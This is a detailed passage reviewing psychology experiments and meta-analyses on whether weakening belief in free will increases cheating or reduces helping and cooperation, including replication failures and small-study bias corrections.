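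Nadelhoffer and colleagues do not give an interval for this gap, but it can be calculated from their figures. Dividing the gap of −0.23 questions by the standard deviation of about 3.33 gives an effect size of −0.07. With 491 people in each group, the standard error is √(2/491), or 0.064, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.06. At the upper end of that interval, the statements raised the average reported score by about a fifth of a question out of 15. The 2008 effect size of 0.84 would have raised it by almost three questions.

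The write-up of Study 5 in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* contains two slips, both still present in the manuscript that *Cognition* accepted after peer review. It gives the effect size as 0.13, about twice what the averages imply, and one sentence describes the control group's average as lower, when the figures printed just before it show the reverse. The averages are probably right, because the same sentence calls the result "contrary to predictions", and Vohs and Schooler would have predicted a lower score in the control group. Even if the two averages were printed the wrong way round, the effect would be only 0.07, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.19.

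The table compares the two original experiments with six of the later ones. Positive numbers mean the result went the way Vohs and Schooler predicted.

| Experiment | People | Fall in belief in free will (*d*) | Rise in cheating (*d*) | 95% interval for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, sums | 30 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Vohs and Schooler, coins (corrected) | 119 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
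| Zwaan, online | 150 | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.55 to 0.09 |
| Zwaan, laboratory | 60 | not given | 0.23 | −0.28 to 0.74 |
| *Many Labs 5* | 621 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.22 |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 2 | 283 | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.46 to 0.01 |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 3 | 268 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.33 to 0.15 |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 5 | 982 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.19 to 0.06 |

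The two largest studies rule out an effect larger than about 0.2, and Study 5 alone rules out almost any effect. Failures like these prompted the 2022 meta-analysis, *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, which pooled the cheating results with the other outcomes researchers have measured after such messages.

Study 5 also has weaknesses. Reported scores reflect both ability and honesty, and the large differences in people's ability make changes in honesty harder to detect. Nadelhoffer and colleagues did not score any group's answers themselves, so they cannot tell how much cheating there was. The incentive to cheat was also weak. Vohs and Schooler's students could immediately take a dollar for every extra answer, while someone who cheated in Study 5 got a chance at one of ten bonuses among about a thousand people.

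The statements may also have made people cheat more but try less, so that the two effects cancelled out. In an experiment by Schooler and colleagues with 60 people, those who read an article against free will took longer to get the same number of arithmetic problems right than those who read one in favor, which hints at this. But the effects would have had to cancel out in all three of Nadelhoffer and colleagues' cheating studies, which seems unlikely.

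### What defenders of the original result can say

Several psychologists objected to the online samples. People on Mechanical Turk may be distracted, and many have taken part in enough experiments to recognize a manipulation. Some commenters also pointed out that a programming glitch is hard to believe when a stranger describes it on a web page.

The later studies address most of this. Nadelhoffer and colleagues screened out inattentive people and those who reported taking a similar study, and they used a cheating task that did not need a story about a glitch. Monroe and colleagues' online participants clearly took in the statements, since their agreement that they had free will was 16 points lower than the control group's. Zwaan's version was small, but it was run in a laboratory, with no online participants. Nadelhoffer and colleagues also point out that people mostly read about the science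 of free will at home on a computer. An effect that appeared only in a psychology laboratory would therefore pose little threat to public morals.

The objection about the cover story is harder to dismiss. Vohs and Schooler's students thought they were taking part in two unrelated studies, one with the reading and one with the test. The article does not mention this, but Vohs and Schooler told Nadelhoffer and colleagues about it privately, and it seems to have affected the results. That is plausible, because participants who guess the link between the reading and the test may behave especially well.

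Nadelhoffer and colleagues used the cover story in Studies 2 and 3, where the text failed to change belief. The statements in Study 5 did change belief, but Nadelhoffer and colleagues do not describe using the cover story in that study. Monroe and colleagues ran everything as one study. So no cheating test among the replications has combined the cover story with a successful change in belief. A large study that did both would be worth running.

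I would not expect much from it, though, because this defense fits badly with the idea that disbelief in free will works as an excuse.

To use an excuse, a person has to connect it with what they want to do. If the effect vanishes as soon as people notice that connection, it must come from something other than excuse-making, perhaps from people becoming careless without knowing why.

Another reply is that the messages in the replications were too weak. Schooler and colleagues, including both of the original experimenters, later found that belief in free will was harder to change than they had expected. News-style articles claiming that neuroscientists had disproved free will often had no reliable effect. An essay by Coyne, which tells readers that they are collections of molecules with no real choices, lowered belief more. In a study of 223 people, readers of a pro-free-will article rated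 their agreement with "I have free will" at 84 out of 100, readers of the matching anti-free-will article at 74, and readers of Coyne's essay at 63.

Perhaps an essay that strong would make people cheat, and none of the large replications used it. But Schooler and colleagues also report that several of their own experiments found no effect of the messages on behavior. Monroe and colleagues' statements lowered agreement by about as much as Coyne's essay did relative to the pro-free-will article, allowing for the difference in comparison groups, yet their readers did not steal more. The reply also considerably weakens the original claim, which was that a few minutes with one page of Crick is enough to make people noticeably less honest.

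Vohs and Schooler adapted the coin task from Mazar, Amir and Ariely, who had reported that people cheat less on a self-marked test if they first try to recall the Ten Commandments. When a group of laboratories repeated that experiment for the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, recalling the commandments did not reduce cheating. So researchers have failed to reproduce two well-known claims about this kind of test, that a brief reminder makes people more honest and that a brief message makes them less honest. People's honesty over small sums may be less sensitive to what they have just read or recalled than psychologists believed in 2008.

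If about half of the Utah students belonged to a church that teaches free will as a matter of faith, an attack on it by a Nobel laureate may have unsettled them more than it would unsettle other people. None of these replications set out to recruit a similar group, so this remains possible. The finding would then be about people who lose a belief that their moral teaching depends on, and it would be weak evidence about people who have never given free will much thought.

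## Aggression, helping and cooperation

Warnings about disbelief in free will also rest on experiments testing whether this disbelief makes people less helpful and more aggressive. The psychologists Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Nathan DeWall published three of these experiments in *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free* (2009), a year after the cheating study. Hundreds of researchers have cited the results, but nobody published a replication until 2023.

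### Three studies from 2009

In the first study, 64 people read 15 Velten statements that favored free will, favored determinism or concerned neither. They then read six scenarios in which someone needed help, such as a homeless person asking for money or a stranger wanting to use a cellphone, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they would be to help. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* (Genschow, 2023) reports that the determinism group was less willing to help than either other group.

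With about 21 people per group, a difference between two groups must reach roughly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. In later experiments, statements of this kind lowered belief in free will by only about 0.3 standard deviations. So unless the statements lowered that belief far more than usual in 2009, they changed willingness to help about twice as much as they changed the belief that was supposed to explain the effect.

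Participants also gave up nothing by making these ratings. The ratings may reflect how generous people feel just after reading something, which is a poor guide to what they do when they meet a homeless person.

In the second study, Baumeister and colleagues measured 52 people's belief in free will without first giving them a message. They then told participants about Katie Banks, a student raising her siblings alone after their parents died in a car accident, and asked how many hours they would give to help her. People who believed more strongly in free will offered more time, even after allowing for mood. *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* (Crone and Levy, 2018) gives the size of this link as 0.30, meaning that a person one standard deviation higher in belief offered about 0.3 standard deviations more time on average. For a correlation of that size among 52 people, the 95 per cent interval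 runs from about 0.03 to 0.53. Pledging hours is closer to volunteering than giving a rating is, but participants did not have to keep their pledges.

The third study measured aggression by how much hot salsa participants served to someone they knew disliked spicy food. Those who had read the statements against free will served more. Serving the salsa can stand in for petty spite toward someone who cannot hit back, when the experimenter has supplied the means. It is a weak guide to violence, because anger, alcohol, fear of injury and fear of arrest all matter in a real fight and were absent from this study.

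Schooler and colleagues later measured helping directly. They had 45 people each read a news-style article for or against free will, or a control essay. A person working for the experimenters then pretended to be confused and asked for help, while the experimenters secretly timed how long each participant helped. The article against free will lowered belief in free will, but its readers helped for about as long as everyone else. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect.

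### Giving when the money is real

Harms, Liket and colleagues (2017), in *Free to help?*, tested generosity with real money among 108 Americans recruited online. About half read a New Scientist article that used neuroscience to argue against free will, and the others read about sustainable energy. Each person then made 24 choices between two ways of dividing money with GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households in Africa. The researchers carried out one choice, picked at random.

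The article lowered belief in free will by about 9 points out of 100, after adjustment for differences between the groups, but it did not change average giving. Harms and colleagues found that it reduced giving among non-religious participants. They suggest that religious participants felt more strongly that one ought to help the poor, so the article influenced them less. There were only about fifty non-religious participants, split unevenly between the two groups by chance, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which group had more of them. The result is therefore better treated as an idea for a larger study than as a finding.

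In *Believing there is no free will corrupts intuitive cooperation* (Protzko, Ouimette and Schooler, 2016), the effect on generosity depended on how long people had to think. The 144 participants, also recruited online, played a public goods game. Each had 50 cents and could put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenters would double and split equally among four players. Each cent contributed returns half a cent to every player, including the contributor, so a player earns the most by giving nothing, even though the group earns the most if everyone gives everything.

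Before the game, half the participants read that neuroscientists had shown that the brain makes decisions before people are aware of them. The other half read about nuclear energy. Protzko and colleagues presented the reading as a separate pilot study about mood, so participants would not connect it with the game. They then told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds.

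| Average contribution | Decided within 10 seconds | Waited at least 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Read about nuclear energy | 40 cents | 32 cents |
| Read that free will is an illusion | 28 cents | about 35 cents |

Among hurried players, the message cut contributions by 12 cents (*d* = 0.67, 95 per cent interval 0.2 to 1.14), but it made no reliable difference among those who had to wait. Protzko and colleagues had reasoned that if people use the absence of free will as an excuse, the effect should appear when they have time to think of it. They concluded instead that the message changes people's first impulse, which people then correct if they have time.

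The weak point is the 40 cents. Protzko and colleagues relied on an earlier finding by Rand, Greene and Nowak that people are more cooperative when they have to decide quickly, and their control group seemed to confirm it. But a *Registered replication report* on that finding concluded that time pressure probably has no effect on cooperation. The replicators found a gap of about 10 percentage points when they counted only the players who obeyed the time limits, but they attributed it to selection, since people who manage to answer within ten seconds may differ from those who don't.

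If hurrying does not make people generous, the hurried control group in Protzko's experiment, which had only about 36 people, was probably generous by chance. The message would then look harmful largely because Protzko and colleagues compared the hurried people who read it with an unusually generous group. Nobody can tell from these data how much of the 12 cents that explains.

Even if the result holds, it is not very alarming. In *Telling people there is no free will makes them behave unethically*, a summary for general readers, Protzko describes an impulse that people suppress after a few seconds, so he sees no need to worry about the public learning about the science of free will. The effect would matter mainly for snap decisions, such as whether to let another driver into the lane.

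### Shocks for five cents

The most realistic measure of harm in this literature comes from Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*. They tested 40 people in a Brussels laboratory, in same-sex pairs who were not close friends. Half of the pairs read the Crick text and half read Crick's passage on consciousness. One person then sat across a table from their partner and had two keys. On each of 60 trials, they could press one key to give their partner a painful electric shock and earn 5 euro cents, or press the other key and earn nothing. The partners swapped roles halfway through the session, as both knew they would.

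Caspar and colleagues expected the Crick readers to give more shocks. Instead, they gave 30.9 on average and the control group 41.5.

The difference came entirely from the women; the Crick text had no significant effect on the men. Caspar and colleagues report an effect size of 6.55 for the women, but their *t*-value of 6.46, with ten women in each group, implies about 2.9, which is still implausibly large for one page of reading. The women in the control group may have been unusually harsh, since those who received shocks first went on to give an average of 49 out of 60.

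Participants were also tested in pairs, and in the control group the number of shocks people gave in their second role closely matched the number they had just received (standardized coefficient 0.945). Two people in a pair therefore supply little more evidence than one. Caspar and colleagues analyzed each person separately, although the twenty women formed only about ten pairs, five for each text. They also measured belief in free will only some days before the session, so they could not check whether the Crick text changed it. The experiment is a reason to doubt that disbelief always makes people crueler, but it is too small to show that disbelief makes them kinder.

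The surprising direction of the effect makes sense because the same belief can apply to oneself and to others. Someone who thinks that nobody controls their actions has an excuse for hurting her partner, but also less reason to resent the partner for hurting her. Caspar and colleagues had predicted this second effect and found some sign of it. People tended to repay the shocks they had received, but this pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant among women who had read Crick.

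Lower resentment cannot be the whole explanation, because the Crick readers who went first, and so had nothing to avenge, also gave fewer shocks. Perhaps they expected their partners to be less vindictive, or perhaps reading a bleak text about neurons made them feel gentler toward them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Harms and colleagues describe a similar conflict in charitable giving. If people think they lack control over their actions, they can excuse themselves for keeping the money. But if they think poor people lack control over their lives, they may blame them less for being poor and give more. The experiment found no average effect, which could mean that these two effects cancelled out or that the message had no effect at all.

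Which effect is stronger probably depends on the situation. When someone cheats on a private test, there is nobody to forgive, so only the excuse matters. When two people can hurt each other, both the excuse and forgiveness matter. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same opportunity to harm another person, who provokes only half of them first. If the explanation is right, a message against free will should increase unprovoked harm and reduce revenge.

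### Whether people who believe in free will are nicer

Experiments with messages only measure how people behave shortly after reading a page of argument. Researchers can also check how people behave who have doubted free will for years, of whom there are many. Before 2018, the only such test that Crone and Levy knew of was the Katie Banks study, so they ran four of their own, with 921 Americans recruited online. They had set out to explain why belief in free will goes with good behavior, and were surprised to find no connection between the two.

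In the first study, 210 people received a 10-cent bonus and could give any part of it to the American Red Cross. Nearly half gave nothing, which made differences hard to detect. In the other three studies, people repeatedly chose how to divide money between themselves and a charity they had picked from a list of four. In two of these studies the amounts were much larger, up to about $73 for the participant, but Crone and Levy paid only one randomly chosen person.

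The last three studies also measured honesty. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, which determined their bonus. A lucky roll doesn't show that any one person lied, but if one group consistently reports luckier rolls than another, some of its members are probably lying.

Across the four studies, belief in free will had a correlation of −0.06 with generosity on one questionnaire and −0.05 on the other. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) People who believed in free will were very slightly less generous, though chance could explain this. The 95 per cent interval for the first figure runs from −0.12 to 0.01, well below the 0.30 from the Katie Banks study. The correlations with cheating were −0.03 and −0.05, which chance could also explain.

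Crone and Levy's tasks could pick up real differences between people, even though they were crude and one relied on a single die roll. People who scored higher on moral identity, meaning how much being caring and fair matters to their sense of who they are, were more generous (*r* = 0.17) and reported less lucky rolls (*r* = −0.16).

The participants were anonymous, so they never had to justify what they did. Crone and Levy point out that an excuse is less useful when nobody will ask for one. Disbelief in free will could still matter when a colleague or spouse demands an explanation. About a third of participants in the last three studies also said they had taken part in earlier research on belief in free will, so some may have guessed the purpose of the studies.

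One belief, dualism, did predict honesty. People who held it reported less lucky rolls (*r* = −0.13, interval −0.21 to −0.04). However, Crone and Levy tested 14 links between beliefs and conduct, and 14 unrelated tests would have about a 7 per cent chance of giving at least one result this strong by luck. Dualism had almost no link with generosity (*r* = 0.03).

### Belief in the soul and willingness to help

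Genschow examined dualism more closely. Rejecting dualism is closer to the mechanistic view of mind than rejecting free will is, so if people who doubt the soul help less, that would be more direct evidence than the cheating experiments that believing in mechanism makes people behave worse.

Genschow ran five studies with 1,467 people. The first two were in Germany, and the other three used Amazon Mechanical Turk. In every study, participants filled in the Free Will Inventory, which includes dualism items such as "Each person has a non-physical essence that makes that person unique." He also measured their mood. Each study measured helping differently, except that the third and fourth both used the Katie Banks measure.

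| Study | People | Measure of helping | Free will (*r*) | Determinism (*r*) | Dualism (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 | Likelihood of helping in ten scenarios | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 359 | Hours offered to a researcher who needed volunteers | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 253 | Hours offered to Katie Banks | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 251 | Hours offered to Katie Banks | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
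| 5 | 249 | How often they had helped people in the past | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Pooled | 1,467 | | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The pooled correlation was significantly stronger for dualism than for belief in free will. Belief in determinism had the same pooled correlation as belief in free will, but its correlation varied so much between studies that Genschow could not distinguish the pooled value from zero.

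Genschow then used multiple regression, which estimates how one belief relates to helping among people who are alike on the others. Dualism predicted helping in each study, with standardized coefficients of 0.26, 0.12, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.32, but belief in free will no longer predicted it in any of them. In the second study, each extra point of dualism on a seven-point scale was associated with offering the researcher about 14 more minutes.

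A correlation of 0.26 means that belief in dualism accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences in helping between people, and that is probably an overestimate. The fifth study has by far the largest correlations, and they look strange. People who reported more helping also believed more strongly in free will, determinism and the soul, and were in a worse mood (*r* = −0.40).

One explanation is that some participants agreed with almost everything. The Inventory has no reverse-worded items, so people who tick high numbers throughout will score high on all three beliefs and on past helpfulness. They would get only a middling mood score, below that of a cheerful person who answers carefully, because Genschow reversed the negative mood items before averaging.

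Genschow acknowledges that some people may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, but replies that dualism still predicted helping after controlling for the other beliefs. Those controls help, but they cannot remove the whole effect of this habit, because answers to five items measure it imperfectly. Pooling only the first four studies gives a correlation with helping of about 0.17 for dualism and 0.08 for free will. The two German studies are probably the most trustworthy, because the three beliefs were only weakly related in them. In the other three, people who agreed that everything is determined also tended to agree that people always have free will.

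All five studies also measured what people said they would do or had done. When Crone and Levy asked people to give up real money, the link with dualism almost disappeared. Belief in the soul may go with helping a neighbor but not with giving to charity. It may also go with describing oneself as helpful.

Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that people who lost their belief in the soul would help less, because something else could cause both the belief and the helping. Religion is the obvious candidate. Most religions teach that people have souls and should help others, and Harms and colleagues cite research from Western countries showing that religious people give more to charity and volunteer more.

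Genschow tried to rule out religion as the explanation by including a 19-item scale of religiosity in the fourth study. Dualism had a coefficient of 0.21 when he controlled for religiosity, mood and six measures of the other beliefs, but this was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.050). The simple correlation between dualism and helping in that study was only 0.04, and religiosity had no correlation with helping at all. Because the study found so little link between dualism and helping, it cannot show whether religion explains the link in the other studies.

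Social ties may also explain why people who believe in souls help more. The fifth study asked whether people had helped an acquaintance move house, lent something to a neighbor or given a stranger a lift. Someone who knows many people gets more of these requests, and someone without a car cannot offer a lift. Churchgoers tend to believe in souls, and if they also know more of their neighbors, they will help more often. If this is the explanation, someone who stopped believing in souls after reading a neuroscience book, but kept her friends and her car, would have no reason to stop helping.

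Genschow adds that helping others might strengthen belief in the soul, rather than the reverse. He also suggests that dualists may help selfishly, because they think it is good for their immortal souls. If so, people who stopped believing in the soul would lose a reason to help, though people who never believed in one evidently help for other reasons.

An experiment could settle this if researchers knew how to change belief in dualism, but Genschow notes that they lack a reliable method. Schooler and colleagues tried an article headed "Neuroscientists Discover the Soul is an Illusion", but it did not change belief in the soul. Even if researchers could lower belief in dualism by 0.29 standard deviations, the average effect of messages against free will, and the correlation of 0.26 were entirely causal, helping would fall by only 0.29 × 0.26, or about 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting that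 reliably would take about 2,800 people in each group.

### What other researchers have repeated

The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a network that promotes replication, keeps an online atlas of attempts to repeat published studies. It lists three attempts to replicate Vohs and Schooler's cheating study, all of which failed. For *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, it lists one replication, by Genschow, which it classes as a success.

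That label is generous, because Genschow's studies were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different methods. They support the claim that people who believe in free will say they are somewhat more helpful. None of them used a message, so they do not test whether reading determinist statements makes anyone less helpful, which was the point of the first 2009 study. Genschow could not have copied that study exactly, because the original article describes only two of its scenarios.

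Genschow's third study is the closest replication of the second 2009 study, using the same story about Katie Banks with almost five times as many people. The correlation between belief in free will and hours of help offered was 0.09, which is not significant, and its confidence interval (about −0.03 to 0.21) excludes the original correlation of 0.30. FORRT based its verdict on the pooled result, which depends heavily on the fifth study.

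Seto (2026), in *Belief in Free Will*, still presents the 2009 findings as evidence that disbelief makes people behave worse. She attributes the field's failed replications partly to messages that change belief in free will and belief in determinism at the same time. Her own method, which asks people to write about times when they did or did not have free will, does shift belief. But in the experiments she describes, she then measured how authentic people felt, how much time they thought they had for their goals and whether they expected to rise in society, and not how they treated others.

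She also cites a 2013 study by Alquist, Ainsworth and Baumeister, in which people who read messages against free will conformed more to others' opinions. FORRT's *Determined to conform* entry lists one replication attempt, by Smith in 2025, which found no effect on conformity.

FORRT lists no replication of the dualism result or the salsa experiment, so the evidence that disbelief in free will makes people more aggressive is still a single study from 2009.

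## What the experiments show when pooled

The 2022 meta-analysis of how far messages shift belief in free will also pooled data on how people behaved after reading them. On average, they behaved somewhat worse. But the effect tended to be smaller in larger experiments, and when the team adjusted for this, no effect remained. Several team members, including Schooler, had published such effects themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

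### The averages before correction

The team grouped 23 experiments on cheating, helping, prejudice, envy and victim-blaming under antisocial behavior, and reversed the scores for helping so that a positive number always meant worse behavior. The average effect was *g* = 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.55. The average person who received an anti-free-will message behaved worse than about 63 per cent of the comparison group.

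The average effect on behavior is suspiciously large. The messages lowered belief in free will by only 0.29 on average, and an effect that works through belief should be smaller than the change in belief. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

The team also pooled results for cheating, conformity and punishment, each of which at least five experiments had measured. The cheating experiments also count toward the 23.

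| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval | Published | Unpublished | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behavior | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

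Only the first average is clearly different from zero. The interval for cheating is so wide that it includes both a slight gain in honesty and an increase in cheating as large as the one Vohs and Schooler reported in 2008.

Published experiments found larger effects than unpublished ones on all four outcomes. For antisocial behavior, the average effect in unpublished experiments was 0.15, which was not statistically significant. The reported test implies an interval from about −0.14 to 0.44, which is compatible with no effect and also with a fairly large one. The gap between published and unpublished experiments could also be due to chance (*p* = .095). "Unpublished" means unpublished when the team collected the data, so it includes the cheating studies by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, which were published in a journal soon afterward.

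The cheating average is probably too high even before any correction. The team lists only two of the three cheating experiments that Nadelhoffer and colleagues published, all of which found no effect. *Many Labs 5* also appeared too late for the main analysis. When the team added that paper's five experiments as a check, the average fell to 0.27 for cheating and 0.29 for antisocial behavior.

### Correcting for small studies

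The standard error is roughly how far chance typically moves a result from the true value. With two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of an effect size is about √(2/*n*), so it shrinks as a study grows. When there is small-study bias, effects tend to be larger in studies with larger standard errors.

The correction uses this pattern. Here are four invented studies:

| Invented study | People per group | Standard error | Effect size |
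|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| B | 200 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| C | 50 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| D | 22 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The simple average of the four effects is 0.345. Meta-analysts usually give precise studies more weight, and weighting each study by one over its squared standard error lowers the average to 0.16. Even that may be too high, because the smaller studies still raise it.

The next step is to plot each effect against its standard error and fit a line. In this example, the points fall exactly on the line, and every extra 0.10 of standard error adds 0.20 to the effect. A study with a standard error of zero would have infinitely many participants, so the height of the line there estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Study A has a standard error of 0.05, so following the line down to zero standard error lowers its effect by 0.10 and leaves only 0.02.

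Each invented effect is also 2.0 to 2.4 times its standard error, just over the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so selective publication could produce such a line even if the true effect were zero.

The team used this method, called PET, and a variant called PEESE, which fits the line to the squared standard error. Squaring makes the differences among large studies tiny, so PEESE corrects less. In the invented example, it gives 0.11. The team reported both because PET tends to underestimate real effects and PEESE tends to show an effect where none exists.

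In the real data on antisocial behavior, the slope was 3.01, so a study with 50 people per group would tend to report an effect about 0.3 larger than a study with 200 per group. PET and PEESE both gave corrected effects of 0.00 for antisocial behavior, cheating, conformity and punishment.

Eight results are exactly 0.00 because of the team's rules. A steep line can cross an effect of zero before it reaches a standard error of zero, which would imply that messages against free will make people behave better. The team regarded such reversals as overcorrection and recorded them as 0.00. The zeros therefore mean that the correction removed at least the whole effect, not that the effect was precisely measured as zero.

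The method also assumes that small studies report larger effects because of bias, though they might instead have been better at producing the effect. The team suggests that some laboratories may have had more motivated participants or a more convincing cover story. But it also notes that experimenters there may have expected the effect and unintentionally hinted at it to participants.

### The p-curve

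The team used a second method, the p-curve, because studies in this literature have measured outcomes as varied as gratitude, risk-taking and brain activity before a movement. An average effect across all of them would mean little. A p-curve uses only the *p*-values of the significant results, not the size of the effects. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true effect.

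If none of the effects is real, significant *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and .05, so about a fifth of them fall below .01. If the effects are real, the *p*-values cluster near zero. In studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, about three quarters of the significant results fall below .01. The test therefore checks whether the significant *p*-values cluster near zero. It also examines those below .025 separately, because researchers who keep trying analyses until one gives a significant result tend to stop just under .05.

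The team collected 49 experiments with significant effects. The curve was almost flat but narrowly passed the formal test, which suggests that at least one of the effects is real. The curve no longer passed when the team removed the most significant result, a 2018 experiment by Ching and Xu.

Ching and Xu studied how gender neuroessentialism, the idea that gender is rooted in the brain, affects prejudice against transgender people. This idea is mechanistic in a sense, but it is very different from the claim that people lack free will. Even if the result is solid, it is weak evidence that doubting free will makes people behave worse.

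Many papers reported more than one relevant test, and the team had used the first. Using the second instead gave stronger evidence of an effect, which held up when the team removed the strongest result. The team then looked only at experiments in which the message had measurably changed belief. In these, the first tests gave no evidence of an effect, and the second tests gave some, but it did not hold up without the strongest result. Evidence for an effect therefore held up in only one of the four analyses, though the p-curve did not show that the effects were absent.

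### Reasons to doubt the null result

The team does not conclude that belief in free will has no influence on behavior. It notes that a lack of evidence for an effect is not evidence against one, and the numbers support this caution.

The corrections work poorly when there are few studies or when the studies differ a lot. The results for cheating, conformity and punishment are especially shaky because each comes from six to nine experiments, and the team warns that its test for small-study bias may give false positives for these outcomes. Antisocial behavior has more experiments, but they cover very different acts.

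Any effect may also be too small for these experiments to detect. The team cites research showing that interventions change behavior about half as much as they change intentions. If beliefs work similarly, the effect on conduct would be about 0.15. An experiment with 90 people per group, about the average in the meta-analysis, would detect an effect that small roughly one time in six. The average of all 23 experiments has a standard error of about 0.11, so it would usually miss such an effect too. The large replications set a tighter limit on the size of any effect on cheating.

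The effect on conduct was no larger in experiments where the message worked, although it should have been if the null result came from messages that failed to change belief. The ten experiments in which the message significantly changed belief had an average antisocial effect of 0.30, and the other 13, which had either failed to change belief or not measured it, averaged 0.37. This counts against the theory that a change in belief makes people behave worse, because something else may have worsened behavior in the second group. For cheating alone, the experiments with a successful message did show a much larger effect (0.94 against 0.02). But three of the four results behind the 0.94 come from Vohs and Schooler's own paper, so they are not independent confirmation.

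The team offers several explanations for why a real link might not appear in these experiments:

- The messages are weak, and the people they can sway are probably those whose beliefs were never strong, and weak beliefs seldom guide behavior.
- The effect on belief fades during the session, so it may be gone before participants have a chance to misbehave.
- The messages also change belief in the soul and in fate, and may leave people generally confused. These changes could push conduct in opposite directions.
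- People may hold moral convictions separately from their views about free will. Someone can become less sure that she could have acted otherwise and still be certain that stealing is wrong.

If the messages were too weak or faded too fast, a stronger and more lasting one might still do harm. But if people keep their morals separate from their metaphysics, even a message that fully convinced them would do little, and the warnings about disbelief in free will would be mistaken.

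Genschow adds participants' suspicion to the list, because one attempt to repeat the cheating result found signs that suspicion can weaken the message's effect. Readers of a magazine article would be less likely to suspect that someone was about to test their honesty.

*Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* (2023) sets out this kind of defense more generally. To test a theory about belief and conduct, researchers must also assume that participants paid attention to the text, understood it and found it convincing, and that the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. When an experiment finds no effect, any of these assumptions could be wrong, and the theory might still be true. But successful experiments may also have other explanations, such as demand effects or something else in the message. A theory is also hard to test if its defenders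 blame the assumptions for every failure, so this defense is useful only if someone fixes the suspected problem and runs the experiment again.

### Experiments since the search closed

Katzir and Genschow (2022), in *Automatic or controlled*, fixed the problem of weak messages in a study of self-control, which should suffer if people who doubt free will stop making an effort. The 204 British participants read a text for or against free will and worked through related statements, the combination that had changed belief most in the meta-analysis. The two groups then differed in belief by 0.70 standard deviations, more than twice the usual gap.

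Participants then did 448 trials of a sorting task with changing rules. In tasks of this kind, a green triangle might call for one key when people sort by color and another when they sort by shape, so they have to suppress the rule that doesn't apply. Katzir and Genschow measured how much the conflicting rule slowed people down or caused errors, and took two measures of how strongly people had suppressed it.

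Katzir and Genschow used Bayes factors to weigh the evidence. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times more likely if there is an effect than if there is none, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. They planned to stop early if every measure reached one of these limits, but they reached their maximum of about 100 people per group first. Most of the evidence favored no effect, though less decisively than they had hoped. Their simulations showed that the design would find evidence for a true effect of 0.5 about 89 per cent of the time, but would often miss an effect of 0.1 or 0.2.

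Another experiment on self-control, by Rigoni and colleagues in 2013, found that people who had read the Crick text slowed down less after making a mistake, which psychologists take as a sign of weaker control. In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment online with the same text and task and more people, but this result did not replicate either.

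*Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (2026), by Kathi Diel and colleagues, reports an experiment with a very large effect on how people feel, but it first analyzes two existing sets of data on everyday mood. In one, 429 people in Germany answered phone prompts for six days about whether they felt good or bad at that moment. Each extra point of belief in free will on a seven-point scale went with 15 per cent higher odds of feeling good, after allowing for life satisfaction, religion and several other things. People felt good in 79 per cent of reports, so an extra point would correspond to about 81 per cent. In the other, 952 people from five European countries rated their happiness during the 2024 European football championship, and those who believed more in free will were again happier. These links are small, and happier people may find it easier to believe that they control their lives.

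In the third study, a preregistered experiment, 1,053 adults read either that science supports free will or that it refutes it. They chose three matching statements and described a personal experience to illustrate each. After each description, they rated how they had felt on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). The group that read in favor of free will averaged 5.20 and the group that read against it averaged 3.25, a difference of 1.77 standard deviations. *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports this as evidence that encouraging belief in free will makes people feel better.

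The design does not support that conclusion. One of the statements against free will was that a person cannot override the genetic and environmental factors that sometimes influence her behavior. A participant asked for an example from her own life would probably think of a time when she lost control or gave in, and the question was how she felt after that experience. The other group had to think of times when they had overcome such influences. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people felt better after their successes than after their failures. There was no neutral group, and the manipulation check asked what the text had said about free will, so we don't know whether participants' own beliefs changed. The result is weak evidence about the effect of those beliefs on mood, and it is not evidence about conduct.

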